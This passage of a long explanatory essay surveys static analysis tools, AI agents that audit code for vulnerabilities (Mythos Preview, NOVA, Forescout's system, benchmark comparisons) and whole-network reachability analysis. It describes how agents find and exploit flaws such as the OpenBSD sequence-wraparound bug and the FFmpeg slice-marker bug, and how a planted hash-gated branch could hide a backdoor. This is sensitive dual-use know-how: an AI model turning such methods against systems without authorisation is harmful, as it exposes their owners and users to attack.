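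Astrée, a sound analyser for C, takes advantage of this by using abstractions chosen to suit flight-control software. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool's page at ENS, the Paris school where it originated, reports that in 2003 it proved the absence of run-time errors in 132,000 lines of control software for the Airbus A340. The analysis took an hour and 20 minutes on a PC. AbsInt, which now sells the tool, claims in *Fast and sound static analysis* that general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. AbsInt has an interest in that comparison, but even at 1%, someone would have to read 1,000 false alarms for a program with 100,000 operations.

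An analyser can also save work by analysing each function once and recording a summary of what it does. Suppose a program calls 20 functions in a row, each with 4 paths. The whole program has 4²⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. If the analyser summarises each path of each function separately, it needs only 80 summaries.

If the analyser follows every combination of the 80 summaries, it is back to a trillion cases, so it has to merge cases or drop detail. In doing so it may lose a connection between the 3rd function and the 17th. In the proxy example, "the output contains no `..`" is true of the proxy but doesn't help in analysing a server that decodes the path again. For the repaired proxy, "no amount of further decoding will produce `..`" would be enough. A summary can be that short if somebody knows what it needs to include.

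*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two tools that work from summaries. Infer looks for crashes and other errors in code bases of tens of millions of lines. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it found a function that could return a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) to a caller that didn't expect one. The chain of events took 61 steps, through several levels of function calls. Zoncolan tracks untrusted data through more than 100 million lines of Facebook's website code. The paper's example closely resembles the proxy attack. An attacker puts `../../users/delete_user/` where the site expects a member's number, and a form for adding someone to a group deletes the user's account.

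Summaries get more difficult when functions change memory through pointers, since a write through one pointer might alter the data behind any other. Infer handles this with separation logic. The formula P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. A function that swaps the contents of two memory cells then has this summary:

before: p ↦ a ∗ q ↦ b  
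after: p ↦ b ∗ q ↦ a

Here p ↦ a means that the cell at address p contains a. The frame rule lets a caller add "∗ R" to both lines, where R describes any separate part of memory, because the function can't have touched it. So the summary never needs to mention the program's other records, even if there are a million of them. Infer also produces the "before" line itself, by working out what memory a function needs to run safely.

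Bounded search saves work by stopping early. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) describes Pulse∞, an extension of Infer that looks for loops that never end. The tool goes round each loop a few times and checks whether it has returned to the same abstract state. In `x = 1; y = 0; while (x) y++;` the value of `y` changes on every pass, but the loop's condition depends only on `x`, which stays at 1, so the tool reports an endless loop. In the paper's benchmark, Pulse∞ found 15 bugs with a limit of 20 passes, and 14 of them with a limit of 3. Across more than 100 million lines of code, it found over 30 previously unknown problems and raised 203 false alarms.

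That is a striking record on a problem that no procedure can solve in general. But Pulse∞ only looks for evidence that a loop is endless, so a program may still run for ever even if Pulse∞ reports nothing.

The table gives the largest code bases for which the makers of these tools report results.

| Tool | What it looks for | Largest code reported | Time | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée | Run-time errors, data races | Over 10 million lines (AbsInt) | Not stated; 80 minutes for 132,000 lines in 2003 | Yes |
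| Infer | Crashes, races between threads, leaks and others | Tens of millions of lines (Distefano and colleagues) | Can exceed an hour for one whole app | No |
| Zoncolan | Untrusted data reaching sensitive operations | Over 100 million lines (Distefano and colleagues) | Under 30 minutes on 24 cores | No; about 11 missed bugs known by 2019 |
| Pulse∞ | Endless loops and recursion | 26 million lines in one project, the Linux kernel (Vanegue and colleagues) | 10 minutes 35 seconds on 32 cores | No |

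The figure for Astrée comes from its seller and is mostly relevant to embedded software, which avoids many features that make other programs hard to analyse. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues at Bosch agree that the tool can handle millions of lines, but write that analysing a whole integrated system may take too long unless one lowers the precision, which causes many false alarms. Analysing modules separately is faster, but the missing context also causes false alarms. The engineers recovered some of this context by automatically inferring contracts between modules, such as "this function never returns a negative number". This cut the number of alarms for braking software by about half.

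Existing tools can track interactions across whole systems, which contradicts a premise of the argument for global causal analysis. Zoncolan does this for a code base about four times the size of the Linux kernel. But it tracks only one kind of fact, the spread of untrusted data, using categories that people wrote after studying past security incidents. No tool tracks every kind of fact at once at anything close to that scale.

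### What intelligence could add

The sceptic in the 2014 forum exchange argued that if analysing an operating system takes more computation than people have, it will take more than an AI has too. This would be right if the amount of work depended only on the program. It also depends on the method, and sometimes very heavily. Consider a loop on a 32-bit unsigned number:

```c
 1  y = 0;
 2  while (more())
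 3      y = y + 2;
 4  assert(y != 7);
```

The last line asserts that `y` is never 7 when the loop ends. Checking every possible value of `y` would take about 2.1 billion checks. An interval analysis is quick, but it gives `y` the whole range from 0 upwards, which includes 7, so it raises a false alarm. The proof is quick once someone thinks of the statement "`y` is even". It is true at the start, adding 2 keeps it true (even when the number overflows and wraps round), and 7 is odd. A statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves is an invariant. "`y` is not 7" doesn't work as an invariant by itself, because 5 satisfies it but adding 2 gives 7.

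An invariant is hard to find but takes little computation to check. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always find one, but people often do, and language models can already propose candidates for a checker to test. The same is true of choosing an abstraction or a useful summary. Experts chose Astrée's abstractions to suit aircraft software, and Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues report that developers could take up to a month to start using the tool properly. An AI that could tailor the analysis to any program in minutes would make sound analysis practical for more programs, even without a breakthrough in solving hard problems.

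Intelligence can also help an analyser decide where to look. Suppose a flaw in the program with 60 independent branches depends on only three of them, as the OpenBSD bug depended on three conditions. There are 34,220 ways to pick three branches and 8 ways to set them, which makes 273,760 combinations to check, compared with 10¹⁸ paths. A good guess about which three branches matter leaves only 8 combinations. This search finds the flaw if the assumption is right, but it doesn't rule out a flaw that involves four branches, so it helps an attacker more than someone trying to prove the program safe.

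There is some evidence of how much these limits matter in practice. In *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking*, Wang, Xu and Asokan (2026) used an ordinary algorithm to step through Python programs and sent a language model a small question at each relevant step, such as what a variable means after an assignment. The model could often supply facts that no handwritten rule contained. For example, one library has a function called `to_markdown` that reads the file at any path it is given. Two standard tools, CodeQL and Bandit, have no rule for that function, so they miss attacks that go through it, although its signature makes its behaviour fairly clear. In 103 open-source projects, the researchers found 15 potential new vulnerabilities, nine of which developers have confirmed.

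The largest program the tool analysed had about 26,000 bytecode instructions, and the analysis took around 14 hours and cost an estimated $3.19. At roughly two seconds per instruction, the language model is extremely slow compared with Zoncolan, which analyses 100 million lines in half an hour. Money is less of an obstacle. If the cost grew in proportion to program size, analysing a program a thousand times larger would cost about $3,200. The cost would probably grow faster than that, because the tool analyses most functions again each time something calls them, but reusing summaries might reduce it. Sums like these are small for a determined attacker or a company with a product to protect.

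The sceptic's objection is strongest where no shortcut exists. Most complexity theorists expect that some finite programs are safe but have no short proof of it, in which case no amount of insight will produce one. How often this happens in practice is unclear. Programmers usually have some reason for believing that their code works, and a reason simple enough for a person to grasp can often become a short proof. Code that is safe only by luck has no such reason behind it, and large systems that many teams have patched over the years probably contain a good deal of it.

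Some cryptographic computations are designed to have no shortcut. Suppose a program fails only when the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled fingerprint, equals a particular value. Nobody knows a way to find such an input that is much better than guessing, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the value got there by accident, an attacker can't find the input either. But a dishonest programmer could choose an input, put its hash into the code, and trigger the flaw at will, while no fuzzer or solver would have a realistic chance of triggering it. An AI couldn't work out the secret input either, but it could read the code and point out that the branch has no legitimate purpose.

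## What AI agents find in code, and what they miss

A language-model agent works much like a human auditor, guessing where a flaw might be and then checking. It doesn't try to cover every run of a program. The limits on computation do little to stop it from finding flaws this way, but guessing can't show that none are left. Security companies and universities published a lot of evidence in 2026 on how well this approach works.

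### How an agent audits code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up that Anthropic used to find vulnerabilities with the model, which it released that April to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. The model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file of constants gets 1, and a file that parses data from the internet might get 5. Separate agents then start from different files, highest ratings first. Each agent has the source code and a running copy of the program in a sealed container, and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. It reads code, forms a hypothesis, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging output if needed. It then either reports that it found no bug or describes one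 and gives an input that triggers it. A final agent reads the reports and discards the trivial ones.

An agent auditing `put` might notice that the table has 16 slots and that line 4 lets position 16 through. It would then search the other files for calls to `put`, to see whether an outsider can choose the position when the key is correct. Finally, it would compile the program with a sanitizer and make such a call. In the proxy example, it could open the configuration file, learn that the proxy forwards requests to the file server, and read both programs with that in mind.

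A fuzzer works without a hypothesis and does not use function names, comments or manuals. A static analyser examines the program's text and applies the same rules to every line each time, whereas an agent reads only part of a large program and may find a flaw in one run that it misses in the next.

Agents also use the older tools. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a trial of GPT-5.5-Cyber on zlib, a compression library that people had already reviewed heavily. The agent decided that reading the code again was unlikely to be productive, so it compiled versions with sanitizers, reused the project's own tests as sample inputs, and wrote fuzzing harnesses for around a dozen entry points. When one test crashed, the agent worked out that the crash required a state a real caller was unlikely to create, and set it aside. People used to have to sort real crashes from false alarms like this one themselves.

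Models are often wrong about code they have only read, so it matters to run the program. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) gives the rule as "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution" and treats everything else as noise. Its writer committed the faulty network code to OpenBSD in 1998 and later tried an auditing workflow on that code with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Starting from code known to be faulty is much easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system.

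When an agent suspects a memory error, a sanitizer can show whether it is right. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model had found in Firefox, and all 112 were real. Logic errors have no equivalent check. A program that shows one customer another customer's invoice doesn't crash, and a test can show that this happens but not that the program's owner objects to it. The agent has to guess the specification, usually from the names and conventions in the surrounding code.

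### Two old flaws in well-tested code

The OpenBSD flaw shows how much an agent can piece together. When a computer sends data over the internet, it keeps a list of "holes", ranges of bytes that the other side has not yet acknowledged. An acknowledgement gives the start and end of a range. OpenBSD checked that the end was plausible but did not check the start. The missing check was usually harmless, and so was a later line that added a new hole after the last one in the list. That line would fail only if the same acknowledgement had just deleted the only hole. For this to happen, the start of the range had to be no higher than the start of the hole and also higher than every byte acknowledged so far, which seems impossible.

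But the numbers wrap round, and the code compares two of them by the sign of their difference. Suppose a counter runs from 0 to 15 and then starts again at 0. Counting forwards, 13 is seven steps before 4 and seven steps after 6, so this comparison puts it both below 4 and above 6. The real counter has 32 bits, and because the check is missing, a start can be far enough away for the same thing to happen. OpenBSD then writes through a null pointer and crashes.

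Mythos Preview also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for nearly every major service. Each frame is divided into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, which is also the marker for "no slice yet", but the slice counter can go higher. If somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice has the same number as the marker, so the decoder treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as real and writes outside its memory. The ambiguous marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that goes from five slices to six probably reaches no new code that would lead it to try more.

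Carlini and colleagues say that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw above cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. They consider the FFmpeg flaw hard to exploit.

Mythos Preview exploited flaws far more often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz already tests, and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, the fifth level. Opus 4.6 also turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

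These are a company's figures about its own product, and in April it could disclose little of the evidence behind them because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that outsiders can later confirm that the reports existed. Hired experts reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This suggests that the reports are reliable, but it doesn't show how many flaws the model missed.

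More elaborately organised systems have reportedly had similar successes. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that a system of more than 100 specialised agents helped the company's researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in the networking and authentication parts of Windows. Four were critical flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely.

### Fourteen thousand flaws

The largest count of vulnerabilities comes from NOVA, a system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that in two months NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities. For each project, agents work out where outside input enters, which operations could be dangerous, and which paths connect the two. Facebook's Zoncolan also traces such paths, but NOVA uses language models to judge what happens along them. Other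 agents write a test for each suspected flaw and replay it in a clean environment, and people take part only in the final review.

Only 1,121 of the findings, or 8%, fall into classes that suit fuzzers, such as memory errors and resource exhaustion. The other 92% include missing permission checks, file paths that escape a folder, and requests that trick a server into contacting another machine. Most of these would never crash a program, so an ordinary fuzzer would miss them.

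The flaws cluster heavily.

| Language | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Java and related | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |

The top four rows cover 82 projects, mostly large applications, and account for 57% of the findings. An application with 160 flaws very likely has the same mistake in many places. If forty pages of a website all lack a check on who is making the request, an auditor can count forty flaws or one, depending on the convention used.

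Outsiders can't settle such questions. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Palo Alto Networks has not named any affected project, published an identifier for any of the flaws, or said when it reported any of them to the code's maintainers. The company also sells a service that shields customers from flaws before a patch exists, and its article announcing the count recommends that service. "Confirmed" means confirmed by NOVA's own pipeline. That is strong evidence for a memory error, for the reason given above. For a missing permission check, the strength of the evidence depends on whether the agents guessed correctly what the owner meant to permit. None of this makes the total of 14,090 implausible, since other groups are also finding many flaws, but it is one company's claim about its own system.

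When Zou compared NOVA's findings with public records, only 85 appeared there, most of them published two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. If many teams are scanning the same projects with similar models, as Zou assumes, one might expect more overlap. The small number could mean that there are far more flaws than anyone has found, or that other teams have not yet published theirs.

### Measuring the share missed

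Measuring what an agent misses requires a list of known flaws. Forescout, another security firm, had one from its earlier research on TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes how the firm built a system from Claude models and existing tools and ran it on ten stacks, some as source code and some only in compiled form. Code scanners with 32 rules flagged suspicious patterns, and agents then judged whether an attacker could reach the code. Where possible, the system ran the software to trigger the problem, and researchers could step in at that stage.

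The automated part produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99, of which 66 were new. The other 33 were among 82 known vulnerabilities the researchers used for comparison, so the system missed 49 of the 82, or 60%. This result may overstate the system's ability, because the researchers wrote the scanning rules using records from earlier investigations, and seven of the ten stacks had been through such an investigation.

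The system did best with memory errors in code that handles network traffic. It had more trouble with flaws of logic or design, such as a number that should be random but is predictable. This is compatible with NOVA's 92%, which counts only what NOVA found, mostly in other kinds of software. A web application can contain so many missing permission checks that a tool could find hundreds and still overlook most of them. A predictable number is also harder to recognize as an error, because the line that produces it looks fine. To spot the error, somebody has to know that the security of a distant part of the system depends on nobody guessing the number.

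Forescout reports that the work took 90 hours, not counting the time to build the system, compared with about nine months for its earlier manual analysis. Validation took 80 of the 90 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* gives a cost of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 spent on inspecting code divided by all 362 initial findings. The total bill for the models was about $1,200 to $2,300, or $12 to $23 for each of the 99 confirmed flaws, not counting the researchers' time.

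Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. They tested two general coding agents, five research tools built around language models, and four traditional static analysers on 265 known flaws of eight kinds in real C, C++ and Java projects. Not every tool handles every kind of flaw. The table gives the results with the newest model they tried in each tool.

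| Method | Type | Flaws it was tested on | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General agent | 265 | 192 | 28% |
| Codex | General agent | 265 | 165 | 38% |
| INFERROI | Language-model tool | 50 | 33 | 34% |
| IRIS | Language-model tool | 105 | 33 | 69% |
| LLMDFA | Language-model tool | 39 | 1 | 97% |
| RepoAudit | Language-model tool | 110 | 2 | 98% |
| KNighter | Language-model tool | 110 | 0 | 100% |
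| SpotBugs | Traditional | 155 | 23 | 85% |
| CodeQL | Traditional | 265 | 37 | 86% |
| Semgrep | Traditional | 215 | 7 | 97% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional | 110 | 0 | 100% |

The general agents found by far the most flaws in total, although nobody had designed them for this work. INFERROI came close to them on its specialty, resources that a program fails to release, finding 33 of those 50 flaws, while Codex found 39 and Claude Code 45. Codex and RepoAudit used the same model, GPT-5.4. RepoAudit uses it mainly to describe paths through the code in a fixed format and then applies fixed rules to the descriptions, so it misses flaws on any path that the model describes badly. Codex can examine any part of the code. Giving the research tools a newer model hardly increased the number of flaws they found.

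The agents' results also varied a lot with the kind of flaw. Claude Code found 44 of 49 cases where an attacker can make a program open a file outside the permitted folder. Of 25 cases where a program uses memory after releasing it, Codex found 10 and Claude Code found 9. The release and the later use may be far apart, which could explain the difference, but the study doesn't report the distances.

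The researchers then ran all the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, where nobody knew the right answers. Codex gave 44 warnings, nine of them false. Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false. CodeQL gave 6,345 on one media program, and about three-quarters of those sampled were false. Codex did very well by these counts, but the researchers also used it to decide whether each sampled warning was real. They checked a selection of its decisions by hand and agreed with about 94% of them. A model might well be biased toward its own conclusions, and with only 44 warnings, a few wrong decisions would noticeably change Codex's false-warning rate.

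Each method ran only once, and the models may have read about some of the 265 flaws during training. The researchers found no sign of this in the agents' sessions, but a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. On the other hand, these are no longer the newest models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research tasks in an earlier Forescout test, but a year later all of them could do these tasks.

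Competition organisers plant new flaws so that AI systems cannot find them from memory. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other tools. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and 18 real ones, though each team found fewer on its own. The planted flaws probably leave out the strangest kinds, because someone has to think of a flaw before planting it.

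NOVA's makers ran several models on the same 14 projects. The most successful model found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least successful found 139, including 93 that no other model found. The projects therefore contained at least 235 + 93 = 328 flaws, of which the best model missed at least 28% and the weakest at least 58%. Cloudflare saw a similar spread between repeated runs of its own agents.

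All these percentages are shares of flaws that a person or tool has found or planted. No study measures the share of all flaws that an agent misses, and none could without a complete list of flaws. Researchers can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws from how much the results of different searches overlap, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that hidden flaws resemble the ones already found.

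### Why the agents miss things

Many of the missed flaws in the comparison by Li and colleagues could be found without understanding the whole system. In one, a function in the Linux kernel reserves memory for a message and then, six lines later, returns early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file, which is more than 17,000 lines long, for functions that reserve memory. Neither recognised the kernel-specific function used here, `nlmsg_new`, so neither examined the faulty lines.

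The agents missed more flaws in long files than in short ones, which would be expected if searching is their weak point. They also made mistakes about code they did read. In the image library ImageMagick, Claude Code saw that a function releases a block of memory near its end and judged the function safe, although an earlier exit skips the release.

The researchers tested the explanation about names on the 50 memory leaks in the collection by giving four tools a list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project.

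| Method | Found without the list | Found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |

CodeQL, an ordinary static analyser with no language model, scored 28 instead of 3 when given a list of names. This fits the view that missing information limits present tools at least as much as computation does. An agent gets much of its advantage from finding this information itself, but it doesn't find all of it. The obvious next step is to have an agent compile the list and a conventional analyser use it to check every line. IRIS, which works roughly this way, still missed 69% of the flaws it was tested on, partly because its language model misjudges which functions matter.

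Compiled programs contain less information, since most names and comments are gone. Forescout's system first had to reconstruct readable code, which introduced errors. Help Net Security reports that this made the analysis cost about six times as much and take twice as long. Software whose source code is private is therefore harder for outsiders to audit, though it is seldom completely closed. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, notes that nearly all commercial software contains open-source components, which anyone can audit.

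### Right answers for wrong reasons

An agent that finds a flaw need not know why it is one. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, use an example that can be shortened to this:

```c
 1  e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
 2  cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
 3  if (--e->refs == 0) {
 4      free(e->name);
 5      free(e);
 6      audit_log(e->name);
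 7  }
```

Lines 4 and 5 release the memory, and line 6 then uses it. A language model correctly called the code vulnerable and named the right kind of flaw. But it took the comment in line 2 to mean that `cache_remove` releases the entry, and so placed the error in line 3. `cache_remove` only removes the entry from an index. A programmer who trusted the explanation might move line 2 below line 3, but line 6 would still use the released memory.

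Two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair used memory after releasing it, and the other was the repaired version. The models saw a limited piece of code and couldn't run anything. They gave the right verdict on 46% to 60% of the functions, where guessing at random would get 50%, and named the right kind of flaw in at most 16% of the vulnerable ones. Depending on the model, they called both versions vulnerable in between a third and just over half of the pairs, missing the repair that distinguished the two.

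Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of correct verdicts rest on fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed figures vary by model. Between 19% and 34% of the answers, depending on the model, made claims about other functions or a project's conventions that the code provided couldn't support. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, cited outside knowledge such as past vulnerabilities in 44% of its answers, and 61% of what it cited was wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge, so the 60% figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for all language models. More important here, the reasoning was flawed about as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones.

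An agent with tools is in a much better position because it can read `cache_remove`. It can also run the program, which filters out wrong verdicts. But a crash confirms only that something is wrong, which is enough for the weak version of the claim about general AI, while global causal analysis also requires a correct explanation. To address this, Hu and colleagues propose requiring the model to record every reservation, release and use of memory, so that a program can compare the record with the code.

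### How much of this is global

None of these studies sorts its findings by how far apart the parts of each flaw lie in the code, so any judgement about distance has to come from the cases they describe. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws each combine several facts that are harmless separately, and people evidently read the relevant lines for years without connecting them. But those lines sit close together, in the code that handles one kind of acknowledgement or decodes one video format. The agents connected facts within a single component, and found flaws that sixteen years of fuzzing had missed in one case and 27 years of human reading had missed in the other.

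Anthropic's method also divides the work by file. Each agent starts from one file but may open any other it needs. Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a large project an agent can have read. The largest project in their collection, the login system Keycloak, has six million lines. At roughly ten tokens per line, reading it once would take 60 million tokens. Codex never used more than 6 million tokens on any project, and Claude Code never used more than 15 million, including repeated reading. The agents therefore made their findings by opening a small part of the code, which they chose by searching for likely words.

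The tools also made mistakes about how functions and files are linked. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because one function can fail without releasing its memory, but the function that calls it does the cleanup. About a fifth of Claude Code's false alarms, and over a third of CodeQL's, came from losing track of something in another function or file. In the text editor Vim, a language model treated two functions with the same name as successive steps of one run, though one exists only in the Windows version and the other only in the version for the Haiku operating system. The model couldn't have ruled this out from the lines it was reading, because it depends on how people build the program.

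The best evidence for analysis across components comes from NOVA. Besides 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, Zou reports 4,141 cases in which an application's own code could reach such a flaw. In 2,776 of these cases, the system triggered the flaw through the application. The agents had to find a route from the application's input, through its own checks, to the faulty function in the package. A dependency scanner typically reports only that the application includes a faulty version of the package.

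Even so, the route in each of these cases ends at a faulty component. In the proxy example, by contrast, both programs met their own specifications, and the leak came from how they interacted. These studies don't report flaws of that kind separately, so it is unclear whether agents have found many.

*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to look for them. In its example, a payment service reads a request with one purchased library, checks the signature with another, and then transfers the money. The libraries' source code is unavailable. The analyst wants to establish that the service transfers money based only on fields that are signed and valid. The method splits this goal into seven claims. Some are about a single component, such as "the signature check is correct", and one is that the three parts together let through only fields that are signed and safe.

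For each claim, an agent looks for evidence for and against, and grades each as absent, weak or strong. In the example, the signature library's manual strongly supports the claim that the library checks signatures correctly. But the manual doesn't mention some of the fields that the payment code uses, which is weak evidence that the library doesn't cover them. The payment code clearly does no checks of its own. The combined claim therefore looks doubtful, so the agent searches the libraries again with a narrower question. An earlier, general search for problems with the request reader had found nothing specific, but the narrower search finds strong evidence against it, and the combined claim fails.

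Each claim has two grades, which can only go up. Each grade can rise at most twice, so seven claims allow at most 28 changes, and the analysis must end. A mistaken "strong" is therefore permanent, though later opposing evidence can appear beside it. Unlike abstract interpretation, from which it borrows this technique, the method isn't sound, because nothing guarantees that the agent's evidence is correct. Mitchell and Wang invented the libraries and security warnings in their example, and they leave building and testing the system to later work.

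Choosing the claims may be the hardest part. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these could in principle contain a failure like the proxy's. Having an agent carefully assess every combination would be too expensive, so it would have to guess which ones to assess, much as Mythos Preview guesses which files to open first.

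## Analysis of whole networks

An agent auditing a large program has to guess which combinations of components are worth checking, but some questions about computer networks require no such guessing because each device does so little. Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header that gives its destination, its sender and a few other details. A router or firewall reads the header, perhaps changes it, and forwards or drops the packet. Tools can therefore calculate what an entire network would do with every possible packet, which helps answer questions such as "Can an outsider reach this database?"

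### Every packet at once

In *Header Space Analysis* (2012), Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown treat a header as a string of L bits, ignoring what they mean. A header is then a point in {0,1}ᴸ, the set of all such strings. A pattern like 0110xxxx, where each x may be 0 or 1, stands for a set of headers, in this case 16.

Every device has a transfer function T. It takes a header h and the port p where the packet arrives, and returns the header and port with which the packet leaves. It returns several if the device makes copies, and none if the device drops the packet. A second function, Γ, carries packets along the cables. After n devices, a packet has become

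Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)))

For each path between two points, the tool applies the same functions to a whole set of headers to find every header that can arrive by that path.

An example network has three devices and uses packets with 8-bit headers. The first four bits give the destination address, and the last four give the type of service, such as web or mail. The database has the address 0110. Packets from outside pass through a firewall, then a translator that swaps one address for another, then a router. Each device applies the first rule that matches the packet.

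```text
firewall
 1  drop 0110xxxx
 2  pass xxxx00xx
 3  drop everything else

translator
 4  change 1010xxxx to 0110xxxx
 5  pass everything else unchanged

router
 6  send 0110xxxx to the database
 7  send everything else to the office
```

An outsider can send anything, so the analysis starts with xxxxxxxx. The tool finds the overlap of two patterns by comparing them bit by bit. If one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1, the two don't overlap. Where one has an x, the overlap has whatever the other pattern has there. The overlap of 1010xxxx and xxxx00xx is therefore 101000xx.

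| Point in the network | Headers that can occur there | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the outsider | xxxxxxxx | 256 |
| Leaving the firewall | xxxx00xx, except those starting 0110 | 60 |
| Leaving the translator | 011000xx, and 56 that it left unchanged | 60 |
| Arriving at the database | 011000xx | 4 |

Running the functions backwards shows that the last four packets had headers of the form 101000xx when the outsider sent them. So an outsider can reach the database by writing to address 1010. As with the proxy and the file server, the check comes before a change that defeats it. Deleting line 4 makes the last set empty, which proves that none of the 256 headers then gets through.

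Headers in ordinary internet traffic have at least 320 bits, so nobody could test every possible header one at a time. Using patterns avoids this, but the number of patterns can also multiply. If 1,000 patterns arrive at a device with 1,000 rules, up to a million may come out. Kazemian and colleagues assume that in working networks each pattern matches only a few rules, partly because forwarding rules become less specific towards the core. Under this assumption, the running time is at most proportional to dR², where d is the largest number of devices on a path and R is the largest number of rules in one device.

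The method was tested on Stanford University's backbone network, which had 26 routers and switches with more than 757,000 forwarding entries (about 4,200 after compression). A laptop took about 12 minutes to build the model and search for loops. The search found 12 paths on which packets would circle until their hop limit ran out. Each virtual network involved had a working mechanism for preventing loops, but these mechanisms didn't cover traffic that crossed from one virtual network to another and back. A separate check of traffic from the student dormitories to the computer science department took 13 seconds and confirmed all the restrictions that an administrator had described in comments in the configuration file.

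Network managers told the researchers that they keep old filter rules because they are afraid to remove them. They can instead delete a rule in a model of the network and see what changes. So for this one kind of question, a tool from 2012 already does what a general AI would have to do for the strong version of the claim to be true.

The answer holds only for the rules in force when the tool took its snapshot. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues) proposes checking every change as it arrives in networks with a central controller. The method also assumes that the devices follow their rules, but an attacker who takes over the firewall can replace its transfer function with any other.

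### Routes and permissions

Routers mostly work out their own forwarding tables by exchanging messages about available routes, and the tables change when a cable fails. Suppose the database's network has a main connection with a firewall and a backup connection without one. A snapshot of these tables taken while the main connection is working will show no way in.

Batfish, an open-source tool that Ari Fogel and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the configuration files instead. It simulates the exchange of messages, derives the forwarding tables, and follows packets through them. An operator can use it to see what would happen if the main connection failed, or to test a new configuration before installing it. But each simulation covers only one situation. In a network with 40 connections, there are 40 ways for one connection to fail, 780 for two to fail together, and 9,880 for three.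 Neighbouring networks can also announce routes in a vast number of combinations.

Minesweeper, which Ryan Beckett and colleagues published in 2017, checks many such situations at once. It turns the configuration into constraints whose solutions are the stable outcomes, those in which no router would change its routes. It adds the constraint that an outsider's packet reaches the database, and an SMT solver either finds such an outcome or shows there is none. On 152 real networks belonging to a cloud provider, the tool found 120 violations of four properties. Minesweeper ignores the short periods when routers are still settling on new routes. Both tools also depend on an accurate model of how each manufacturer's routers behave, which is hard to get from the manuals alone.

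Someone still has to specify what the network should prevent. *Checking beliefs in dynamic networks* (2015) calls this a major obstacle and gives "customer VMs cannot access controllers" as an example of a rule worth checking. (A VM, or virtual machine, is a simulated computer that a cloud customer rents.) Network operators often know many such rules but have written none of them down.

In a cloud service, whether a packet can arrive may matter less than whether the service will accept the request inside it. Customers share the same public addresses, and access policies decide who may do what. Amazon's Zelkova translates a policy into a formula and asks an SMT solver whether any request r satisfies

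allowed(r) and not denied(r) and outsider(r)

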